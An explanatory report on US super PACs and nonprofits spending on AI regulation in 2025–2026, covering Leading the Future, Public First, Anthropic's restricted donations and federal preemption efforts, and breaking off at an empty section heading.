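# AI super PACs and the politics of AI safety regulation in the United States, 2025–2026

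## What is a super PAC, and why did AI regulation become a campaign issue in 2025?

AI super PACs are American political committees that spend money on elections to influence how government regulates artificial intelligence. The first large one, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with money from AI investors and executives who opposed strict rules and wanted one set of national rules in place of state laws. A rival network, Public First, formed to back candidates who favor safeguards. Both were active in the 2026 elections. Two court rulings in 2010 made super PACs possible, but the regulation of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, became a campaign issue only in 2025, when the federal government dropped its rules and then failed to stop the states from writing their own.

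### Campaigns, super PACs and nonprofits

Candidates for the US Congress raise money through campaign committees, and federal law limits how much each donor may give. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) collects spending reports and enforces that law. An individual may give a candidate $3,500 per election, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). The primary, in which voters choose a party's nominee, and the general election in November count separately, so one person can give a candidate $7,000 in total. Corporations may not contribute to candidates. An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, can collect up to $5,000 a year from each individual, and the amount it can give each candidate is also limited.

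A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums, but it may not give money to a candidate or a party. Instead, it pays for advertisements, mail or door-to-door canvassing itself. These purchases are independent expenditures, which means spending that openly calls for a candidate's election or defeat ("vote for Smith") and is not coordinated with any campaign. *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, a Congressional Research Service overview last updated in 2016, explains that the group and the candidate may not communicate about certain strategic information or about timing. Otherwise, a donor could get around the contribution limits by having the super PAC pay the campaign's bills.

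The first of the two rulings came on January 21, 2010. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film critical of Hillary Clinton and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it free on demand shortly before the 2008 presidential primaries. Federal law barred corporations from spending their own funds on such material, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban. According to the FEC's summary, the justices accepted that government may limit contributions to candidates, since a contribution can buy a favor, but held that independent spending does not cause corruption or the appearance of it. They left in place the ban on corporate contributions to candidates and upheld the disclosure rules.

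Two months later, on March 26, a federal appeals court in Washington applied that reasoning to donors. SpeechNow, a group of individuals, wanted to pool money for independent expenditures, but the law capped each person's contribution at $5,000 a year. A lower court had sided with the government early in the case, reasoning that "nominally independent" groups could serve as channels for corruption. The appeals court disagreed, holding that because independent spending cannot corrupt, contributions to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt either. It upheld the duty to register and report donors, according to the FEC. The commission put the rulings into effect that July, without a new law from Congress, when it advised two organizations that they could raise unlimited sums for independent spending. Such groups, known as super PACs, may now accept contributions from corporations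 and unions as well as individuals.

The Congressional Research Service reports that critics regard many super PACs as extensions of the campaigns they help. The separation between the two is limited in places. A candidate may ask donors to give a super PAC up to $5,000, and may possibly attend a fundraising event where other people ask for far more. Supporters answer that super PACs leave people and companies free to spend what they like on political speech. A donor can give a super PAC $1 million in one payment to support a candidate, whereas the campaign itself would need 143 donors giving the maximum for both the primary and the general election to raise that much.

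The remaining groups are nonprofits, which are named after sections of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, a category that includes research and educational organizations, and its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. According to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, a charity may register voters or publish a neutral voter guide, but it may not support or oppose a candidate. It may lobby for legislation only as a minor part of its work. Chung (2024) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* that a charity can choose to have the IRS judge its lobbying by a numerical test, which imposes a 25% tax on spending above a limit of at most $1 million a year.

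A 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organization, can do much more political work. The IRS allows it to make lobbying its main activity and also to work in elections, as long as election work is not its main activity.

| | Candidate's campaign | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) | 501(c)(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most an individual may give | $3,500 per election | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| May take corporate money | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
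| May urge a vote for or against a candidate | Yes | Yes, independently | Yes, independently, if elections are not its main activity | No |
| Public can see who gave | Yes | Yes, but the named donor may be a nonprofit | Generally no | Generally no |

The last row matters most for tracing the money. A 501(c)(4) can give to a super PAC, whose report then lists the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's donors. Political spending whose original donors stay hidden in this way is called dark money. Petry (2026), in *Dark Money Strategies Evolve to Keep Funders Hidden*, put it at at least $1.9 billion in the 2024 federal races, nearly twice the previous record from 2020. Both AI networks pair super PACs with a 501(c)(4).

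### Why primaries in safe seats are cheap

In most U.S. House districts, one party is so far ahead that its nominee is almost certain to win in November. The primary effectively decides who wins these safe seats, and far fewer people vote in it. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district in November and 60,000 vote in the dominant party's primary. A million dollars of advertising would come to about $3 per voter in November and almost $17 per voter in the primary. If four candidates split the primary vote and the state has no runoff, 20,000 votes may be enough to win the nomination and, almost certainly, the seat.

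Each advertisement is also likely to have more effect in a primary, where voters usually can't rely on the party label that most of them follow in November. Several candidates may be almost unknown, so a few weeks of television and mail can supply most of what a voter learns about them. The candidates themselves have to raise money in contributions of $3,500 or less. And because the seat will stay with the same party whoever wins, an outside group can support a Democrat in one district and a Republican in the next without taking sides in the contest for control of Congress. This suits groups focused on AI regulation, which had supporters and opponents in both parties in 2025.

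Outside money can buy attention cheaply, but attention does not guarantee a win. A well-known incumbent can survive heavy hostile advertising, and an opponent can make the outside money itself an issue. State legislative races cost even less because the districts are usually much smaller, although state law governs what donors may give to candidates in those races.

### The federal turn of 2025

At the start of 2025, the nearest thing to a federal safety rule for frontier AI was an executive order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies that the next president can cancel. President Joe Biden issued it on October 30, 2023. It required red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave) and reports to the government for certain powerful models, and it placed further requirements on large computing clusters. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act,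 a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. The law firm Covington noted in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the requirements might not affect most AI systems, because they applied only to models that posed a serious security risk and met certain technical thresholds.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. It was one of 78 Biden-era actions cancelled by the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A second order followed three days later, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and accounts of the period often mistake it for the repeal. It required White House officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order, and agencies to suspend, revise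 or rescind any that stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI. It also gave officials 180 days to write an AI action plan. Neither order gave developers a new testing or reporting duty to replace the old one.

States could still regulate AI, but in June 2025 Senate Republicans tried to stop them with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in Trump's tax and spending bill. Lawyers call the displacement of state law by federal law preemption. Under the Senate version, a state that wanted certain federal broadband funds would have to leave its AI laws unenforced. The June 5 text concerned $500 million in new funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, but Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, argued that later wording put the broadband program's whole $42 billion at risk.

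Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the proposal the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and listed the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks as supporters. The opposition was unusually broad. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell's office counted 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organizations as far apart as the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who worried about state laws on children's safety and privacy, first made a deal with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who was negotiating for the moratorium. The deal would have cut the moratorium to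 five years and exempted some kinds of state law, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

The deal collapsed during an all-night session of votes on amendments. Blackburn then joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the moratorium, and early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so, as Reuters reported that day in *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). The question was less settled than the margin suggests. A five-year version had seemed within reach only days earlier, and many senators who voted to remove this text were not promising to oppose every other form of preemption. Leading the Future launched the following month.

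Supporters tried again in the autumn with the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as one that must pass. Most successful federal AI legislation since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 has gone through this bill, as *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes. Sacks led a late push to insert preemption, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. Democrats objected, as did several Republican lawmakers and governors. On December 2, Steve Scalise, the second-ranking Republican in the House, told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure and that his party was looking for others. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) treated his remark as a sign of defeat. The sponsors had never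 publicly settled on a text, and Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) could not establish what the moratorium would have covered. Congress passed the defense bill that month without preemption but with many other AI provisions.

Trump then acted alone. On December 11, 2025, he signed the order that appears as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its stated aim was a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of fifty state ones, and it put several agencies to work:

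- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of their remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when existing consumer law already overrode state rules that force models to alter truthful outputs.
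- Two White House advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft had to leave alone state laws on child safety, on most data center matters and on the states' own use of AI.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a regulation authorized by Congress can preempt one, so the order relied on lawsuits, funding conditions and a request for legislation. Its first deadline was January 10, 2026, and the Commerce list was not due until March. At the end of 2025, the order had put pressure on the states but had not removed any of their laws. The pressure fell on safety rules in particular because the Commerce list had to include state laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose or report information, and the frontier AI laws that states had begun to pass rely mainly on disclosure and reporting.

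### Why state lawmakers became targets

At the end of 2025, no general federal law required developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities or report the results. As of July, Congress had not taken up any comprehensive AI bill and had legislated only on sexually explicit deepfakes, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. States had been far more active, with Reason counting nearly 100 state AI laws that stayed in force after the Senate vote and nearly 1,000 further proposals. Most had little to do with catastrophic risk. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) mentions algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and transparency as typical subjects. But California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, placed safety duties directly on frontier developers.

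A developer that offers the same model across the country will often find it simpler to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere than to run a separate product for each state, so a bill that a single legislator drafts in Albany or Sacramento can set terms for the whole industry. Companies that opposed this could ask Congress to preempt state laws, but Congress had now declined twice in six months. Until it agreed, they would have to fight bills one state at a time. Advocates of safety rules could win in the states, but a single paragraph in a federal bill could still undo those wins.

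Both sides therefore had reason to care about the state legislators who write safety bills and the members of Congress who would vote on whether to override those bills. Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly, entered a Democratic primary in 2025 for a safe House seat in Manhattan. Spending against a candidate like him could deny him a vote in Congress. It could also work as deterrent spending by discouraging legislators in other states from introducing similar bills.

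## Who built the industry's super PACs, and how were they meant to influence lawmakers?

On August 15, 2025, six weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, AI investors formed Leading the Future to pursue the same goal through elections. The organization went public ten days later, announcing $100 million in backing. It was run by Zac Moffatt, a Republican, and Josh Vlasto, a Democrat. Moffatt had been a digital director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and had co-founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the Republican National Committee. Vlasto had been press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports that he had also been a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, since 2023.

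The launch followed talks between Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Chris Lehane, chief global affairs officer of OpenAI. Lehane had helped start Fairshake, and before that he ran policy for Airbnb. A person who worked with him there described the goal as "intimidation", according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*.

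The group's announced backers were Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The group planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

Leading the Future takes in the large donations and passes money to its affiliates. Think Big spends in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones, so the network can support candidates of both parties at the same time under different names. Citation Needed, which tracks political money online, also lists a later committee, Building the Future, for candidates who favor data centers. The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, launched in October 2025. It runs issue ads promoting the industry's legislative agenda and does not have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed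 group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

### Money promised and money received

Published totals for the network range from about $75 million to more than $140 million. The lower figures come from reports to the FEC, in which a super PAC must list the money it has received. The higher figures come from the network's announcements, which cover all its affiliates, including the nonprofit.

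Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers August 15 to December 31, 2025, shows that the money came from a few donors. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million on August 22, with half attributed to each of its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million on September 12. Perplexity gave $100,000, and the PAC earned about $210,000 in bank interest. Lonsdale and Conway are not listed as donors.

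The firm and its founders gave another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, which was all the super PAC raised that quarter, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its receipts had reached $75.8 million by June 30, according to Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026). The network's announced total rose to $125 million at the end of 2025 and to $140 million in April 2026. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), from the watchdog Campaign Legal Center, also gives the $125 million figure.

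| Date | Total announced for the whole network | Receipts of the super PAC Leading the Future alone | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | $100 million | $25.1 million | Moore; Leading the Future |
| End of December 2025 | Over $125 million | $50.3 million | Campaign Legal Center; Leading the Future |
| End of March 2026 (announced total: mid-April) | Over $140 million | About $75.3 million | Axios |
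| End of June 2026 | No figure | $75.8 million | Fearn |

Much of the gap comes from donations promised in installments. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. They never made the second payment. Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million over the same two years. The two commitments total $100 million, which suggests that the launch figure consisted mainly of pledges.

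The $140 million is harder to reconcile because it exceeded the super PAC's receipts at the time by about $65 million. If it included the Brockmans' missing $25 million, about $40 million is still unexplained. That could be money in the nonprofit or in state committees, or further pledges. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* says Build American AI almost certainly has undisclosed donors. Nobody outside the network can confirm the $140 million without Build American AI's accounts.

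Adding up the committees' separate reports would also give the wrong total, because it would count transfers between them twice. Leading the Future sent $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission between December 2025 and June 2026, so a simple sum would give almost $116 million instead of $75.8 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a still larger figure, over $180 million, but it covers AI companies, executives and investors on every side, including Anthropic, the developer that funds the rival Public First network.

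### OpenAI and its president

Leading the Future reported no money from OpenAI in 2025, though journalists often link the two. The super PAC's connection to the company is through two OpenAI executives, Brockman and Lehane. Brockman and his wife together gave half of its first $50 million. Lehane took part in the talks before the launch and advised Brockman on his political spending.

Many OpenAI employees disliked the company's association with the super PAC. At a tense meeting in May 2026, they pressed Lehane to clarify it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI then published a statement describing the Brockmans' support as personal and saying that the company neither directed the super PAC nor had "visibility into their operations". Ten days later, in June, Brockman messaged staff that he felt terrible about the distraction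 and had no plans to give more. The message did not become public until the end of September.

The distinction between OpenAI and its president is accurate for the recorded money. It is less complete for how the group began, because Lehane's job was to manage OpenAI's relations with governments. Brockman had also described his political giving as serving OpenAI's mission.

### The argument for one national rulebook

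In its launch press release, the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority", or slow the spread of AI's benefits. Moffatt and Vlasto said that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation, and that they would counter it. McCune argued that the wrong policies would endanger the country's economic strength and national security.

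The case for a single federal framework is that AI models cross state lines, so 50 sets of rules would multiply the cost of releasing one. On this argument, higher costs would slow American developers, and Chinese developers would gain ground because they would face no such delay. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) found the demand for a single framework remarkably consistent across the industry's groups. By April 2026, Moffatt and Vlasto were also saying that the framework should protect "the safety of users, families, and communities".

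Either a strict or a lenient federal law would end the patchwork of state laws, so the case for uniform rules does not settle how strict they should be. Much of the conflict with safety advocates is over how strict to make the rules and whether state laws should give way before a federal standard exists. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws proposed in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The proposal offered no national safety standard in exchange.

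The network's position was close to that of David Sacks, the White House adviser who had pushed for preemption, but the network still irritated the White House. In October 2025 an official complained to NBC News that the group had Schumer's people in charge and would not have the president's blessing. The official said donors should "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world". The network had not consulted the administration about the launch, and the administration feared that the money would help Democrats win back seats in Congress. Yet Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reports many large gifts from prominent Trump allies.

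Supporting Democrats had a practical purpose, however, because a lasting preemption law would probably need votes from both parties. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held fewer than that. Sacks later backed a separate nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, which planned to score lawmakers on their loyalty to Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support and oppose.

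### What Fairshake did in 2024

Leading the Future copied the method of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had raised about $200 million for the 2024 elections. Cryptocurrency companies wanted Congress to replace hostile regulation with laws written for their industry. They supported candidates in both parties, to have allies whichever party won, and concentrated their attacks on a few prominent critics.

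Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California, and she lost in the primary. It also spent $12 million on advertising for the Republican challenger to Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the banking committee and could obstruct crypto bills. Targeting Brown offended allies whose cooperation the industry needed. Conway, a Fairshake donor who was hoping to win Schumer's help with crypto legislation, broke with the group in an angry email, Moore recounts.

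Fairshake and its affiliates spent tens of millions of dollars in important races, but their advertisements "avoided mentioning crypto altogether", according to *The crypto industry was the decisive winner of the 2024 election* (Schwartz, 2024). Few voters cared about digital currencies, so an advertisement about immigration or a candidate's character could move more votes. Politicians, unlike most voters, knew who had paid for the advertisements and why.

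Brown lost, and Stand With Crypto, an industry campaign, counted 261 sympathetic winners in the House and 17 in the Senate. These results do not prove that the money decided the races, since many of those winners held safe seats and Brown was running in a state that Trump carried by about 11 points. Even so, Transformer judged that Fairshake had probably persuaded many politicians to go easy on crypto, because they believed that opposing the industry might bring $10 million of hostile advertising. In 2025, Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of ordinary money.

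The new network also copied the advertising. Before the March 2026 primary in Texas, American Mission ran an advertisement promoting the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the advertisement did not explicitly mention AI, though it did refer to technology investment that would "defeat China".

People disagree about whether the method suits AI. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued that it does not. An important difference from crypto is that voters have opinions about AI. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. A critic of AI companies can mention the industry's attacks in a fundraising email, whereas crypto's critics had little to gain by telling voters that the industry had attacked them.

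### When does a threat deter?

Whether deterrent spending works depends on how the lawmakers who are watching judge their own risk.

Suppose a state legislator is deciding whether to sponsor an AI safety bill. Call the benefit to her *B*. It includes whatever she gains in votes, reputation and the satisfaction of passing a law she believes in. Call the chance that a super PAC will target her *p*, and the damage an attack would do *D*. She sponsors the bill if

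*B* > *p* × *D*

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers describe no real network. A super PAC has $40 million and an effective attack costs $8 million, so it can carry out five. An attack cuts the target's chance of winning her next election by 20 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill is worth as much to her as 4 points. If the super PAC picks its five targets at random, the risk to each sponsor depends on how many there are:

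| Sponsors across the country | Chance of an attack on each | Expected loss | Is sponsoring worth 4 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 20 points | No |
| 10 | 50% | 10 points | No |
| 20 | 25% | 5 points | No |
| 25 | 20% | 4 points | Exactly break-even |
| 50 | 10% | 2 points | Yes |
| 100 | 5% | 1 point | Yes |

When a bill has more than 25 sponsors, the threat is spread too thin to stop any of them, but when it has fewer, each would do better to withdraw. The same budget can therefore leave a bill with almost no sponsors or with many, depending on how many colleagues legislators expect to join them. Because these expectations matter as much as the money, a super PAC has good reason to attack early and in public, while sponsors are still few. Leading the Future announced Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025, before his New York bill had become law.

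Having many co-sponsors protects a bill's author least, because super PACs don't choose targets at random. They can concentrate on the author and leave the co-sponsors alone. In the example, the author of a bill with 100 sponsors might still face a near-certain attack and an expected loss of almost 20 points, while the other 99 face a small expected loss.

If a rival super PAC answers the attacks and halves the damage to 10 points, the break-even number falls from 25 sponsors to between 12 and 13. Raising the benefit of sponsorship from 4 points to 8, for instance by promising to advertise for anyone who introduces a bill, has the same effect. The rival can also force the attacker to spend more on each race, so the attacker can afford fewer attacks and poses less of a threat to other lawmakers.

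By late June 2026, groups favoring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the elections and groups favoring lighter rules had spent $22 million, according to Transformer figures published in Fortune (2026). But a super PAC's threat to lawmakers depends on the money it has not yet spent. On June 30, Leading the Future held $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), while the three Public First super PACs together had about $2.1 million. The nonprofit behind the Public First super PACs did not have to report its reserves in the same way, so the true gap may have been smaller.

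The formula also assumes that an attack hurts its target. If the attack attracts donors and sympathetic coverage, *D* shrinks and can even become a gain. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favors safety rules, made this argument about Bores in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), saying that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future entered his race. Calvin had an interest in saying so, and a candidate's support can rise for many reasons. But one attack that visibly backfires would lower other legislators' estimates of the danger.

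### Why recorded spending can understate influence

If a group's threat to fund attacks on a lawmaker works, the group never has to pay for the attacks. The economists Chamon and Kaplan (2013) studied the consequences of such threats in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*. They started from the old puzzle of why industries give so little if politicians grant favors in return for donations. In 1998, for example, the US sugar program was worth more than $1 billion to sugar producers, whose political committees gave $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle.

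Earlier models treated a donation as a bargain between a donor and one candidate. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, the donor's payments can depend on what both candidates do, so an interest group can threaten to fund a candidate's opponent if she refuses to help. In their example, a group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she withholds support. By agreeing, she gains $2,000 and avoids $10,000 of opposition, so the group gets as much from her as $12,000 would buy in an ordinary bargain. The weaker candidate also makes concessions, worth $8,000, to keep the group from giving more to the stronger one. Chamon and Kaplan compare contributions to an iceberg because public records show only the $2,000, while the threats are nine times as large.

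In the formal model, candidate A cares about her chance of winning, *U*<sub>A</sub>. She agrees to a concession *t*<sub>A</sub> only if

*U*<sub>A</sub>(*t*<sub>A</sub>, *t*<sub>B</sub>, *m*<sub>A</sub>, *m*<sub>B</sub>) ≥ *U*<sub>A</sub>(0, *t*<sub>B</sub>, 0, *M*)

where *t*<sub>B</sub> is her opponent's concession, *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub> are the group's gifts to each of them, and *M* is the most that the group may legally give one candidate. The left side is her chance of winning if she cooperates. The right side is her chance if she concedes nothing and the group gives her opponent the maximum. Since the group doesn't expect to carry out the threat, it can always threaten the full *M*, and it asks for concessions until she is almost indifferent between the two sides.

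In a simple version of the model, the group pays nobody in a close race but still gets concessions worth *M* from each candidate, because each fears that the money will go to the other. The group can therefore have considerable influence with no recorded spending. In a lopsided race, it pays *M* to the likely winner and gets concessions worth 2*M*.

Chamon and Kaplan tested the pattern on House elections from 1984 to 1990. Consistent with the model, committees that gave to both parties rarely funded both candidates in one race, and they gave mostly to likely winners. The test is indirect because the threats themselves leave little evidence, and a donor who only wants access to people in power would also favor likely winners. The study also excluded independent expenditures, which were small at the time but make up most of what a super PAC does.

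Chamon and Kaplan calculated that even with a $10,000 limit on each committee's gifts, the sugar industry could threaten to spend $110,000 in every House race, about $48 million in all and 40 times what it gave. Their theory is more relevant now because of independent expenditures, which they noted have no such limit. A super PAC can threaten to spend whatever it has in the bank. At the end of 2025, Leading the Future held $39.3 million and had reported no independent expenditures of its own.

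Two of the model's assumptions fit the AI networks less well. The first is that candidates know exactly what the group will do, so it never has to attack anyone. A new super PAC has no reputation and may have to carry out an expensive attack before anyone believes its next threat. The second is that a concession is measured by the votes the candidate loses by making it. The more voters dislike a concession, the less of it a given threat can secure, so public concern about AI is an obstacle to the industry's strategy.

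Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, discuss another explanation, that donations are small because they buy little. One contribution is only loosely connected to an election result or a legislator's vote. Spending would also be modest if lawmakers gave way for fear of being attacked, so a low total in the FEC's records doesn't show which explanation is right, and an absence of attacks doesn't prove that lawmakers are afraid. Better evidence of fear would be a legislator who drops or weakens a bill after a threat, while similar legislators who faced no threat keep theirs.

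## Who funded the super PACs that favor AI safety rules?

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and Republican Chris Stewart of Utah, set up a network to oppose Leading the Future three months after it launched. They founded the nonprofit Public First Action in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). They presented it as an answer to the industry's $100 million campaign against AI rules, according to a news summary from the Institute for Family Studies. The largest named donor is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and whose founders left OpenAI in early 2021 over disagreements about safety. But by the network's own totals, more than half of its money came from donors it has not named.

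### How the money moved

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), funds three super PACs. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, which mainly supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which works in Republican races. The third super PAC, also called Public First, reports no independent expenditures. It collects donations, mostly from named individuals, and passes nearly all of the money to the other two.

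Most of the money in the Public First network enters through the nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors, whereas the main donors in the Leading the Future network give to a super PAC, which must disclose them. The table uses FEC filings through September 30, 2026, as compiled in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

| Super PAC | From the nonprofit Public First Action | From the super PAC Public First | From other listed donors | Total receipts |
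|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | $15.40 million | $4.05 million | $0.25 million | $20.74 million |
| Defending Our Values | $7.94 million | $0.30 million | $0.16 million | $8.41 million |
| Public First | $1.00 million | – | $3.91 million | $4.91 million |

The listed donations to Jobs and Democracy add up to about $1 million less than its total receipts, and Transformer does not explain the difference. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) identifies the same three transfers from the nonprofit in the filings.

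The nonprofit had therefore sent its super PACs about $24.3 million. Excluding transfers among themselves, the three super PACs took in about $29.7 million, more than four-fifths of it from the nonprofit. Other published figures are much lower. Citation Needed gives $12.9 million for the three committees because its entry for Jobs and Democracy leaves out most of the nonprofit's transfers. The entry shows that committee raising $2.9 million and spending $16 million.

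In April 2026, the super PACs held less than $3 million between them, while Carson told Axios that the nonprofit had more than $50 million on hand. By June 30 the nonprofit said it had raised over $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organizers credited a backlash against the industry's attacks on candidates who favor regulation. No public filing confirms either the $80 million or Leading the Future's $140 million.

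### Anthropic's two gifts

Anthropic announced its first gift of $20 million to Public First Action on February 12, 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the group would support public education about AI, promote safeguards and help keep America ahead in AI. The company explained that "vast resources" had gone to opposing political groups and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines".

The February statement mentioned no limit on using the money in elections, and news organizations assumed the gift was campaign money. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the company would spend the sum to back candidates. Bloomberg Government described the gift the same way in its headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Transformer later reported that Anthropic had restricted the gift so that it could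 not be used to "influence federal elections".

A second $20 million followed on July 21, bringing the total to $40 million. This time Anthropic (2026) published the condition and applied it to both gifts. The group could use the money only for its "public education and policy mission", and not "to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state, or local office". The wording Transformer had reported was narrower, covering only federal elections.

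### What the restriction can and cannot do

If Public First Action keeps to the condition, every dollar it sends to a super PAC must come from someone other than Anthropic. In the spring, when the nonprofit had sent its super PACs at least $5.5 million, Transformer reasoned that undisclosed donors must have supplied at least that much. By September 30, the nonprofit had sent them $24.3 million. The condition also means that the nonprofit could not have run an election campaign on Anthropic's money alone.

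But money is fungible, meaning one dollar can take the place of another. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million from other donors and plans to spend $20 million on education and $10 million on elections. A company then gives it $15 million for education only. The nonprofit could leave its election budget alone and spend $35 million on education. Or it could move $12 million of the other donors' money from education to elections, and spend $23 million on education and $22 million on elections. Both plans obey the restriction, but the second more than doubles election spending.

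The restricted gift can also raise the amount the nonprofit may spend on elections under tax law. Elections can't be a 501(c)(4)'s main activity, which lawyers often take to mean that they must account for less than half of its spending, though the IRS has set no number. In the example, the gift raises the nonprofit's total budget from $30 million to $45 million, so its limit on election spending rises from just under $15 million to just under $22.5 million. On the same reading, Anthropic's $40 million could allow up to $20 million more in election spending funded by other donors.

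A restriction like this limits election spending only when the unrestricted money runs out, and Public First Action appears to have been far from running out. If its announced total is right, it had raised about $60 million from others by the end of June, more than twice what it had sent to the super PACs by the end of September.

The timing of the transfers fits the idea that Anthropic's gift freed up other money, but does not prove it. Citation Needed lists only $50,000 from the nonprofit to its super PACs in 2025. The nonprofit sent them $5.5 million between February 17 and 24, 2026, within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement. The early March primaries in Texas and North Carolina, where the network was active, would also explain the timing. Settling the question would require the nonprofit's budget from before the gift.

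Education and electioneering are also hard to separate. An advertisement that praises a senator's work on child safety teaches viewers something about policy and may also win the senator votes. The FEC's filer profile *Public First Action Inc* lists the nonprofit under "electioneering communication", which means broadcast advertisements that name a federal candidate shortly before an election, whether or not they ask for a vote. Anthropic's wording seems to rule out paying for such advertisements, but outsiders cannot see which donor's money paid for what.

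### Dario Amodei and the other named donors

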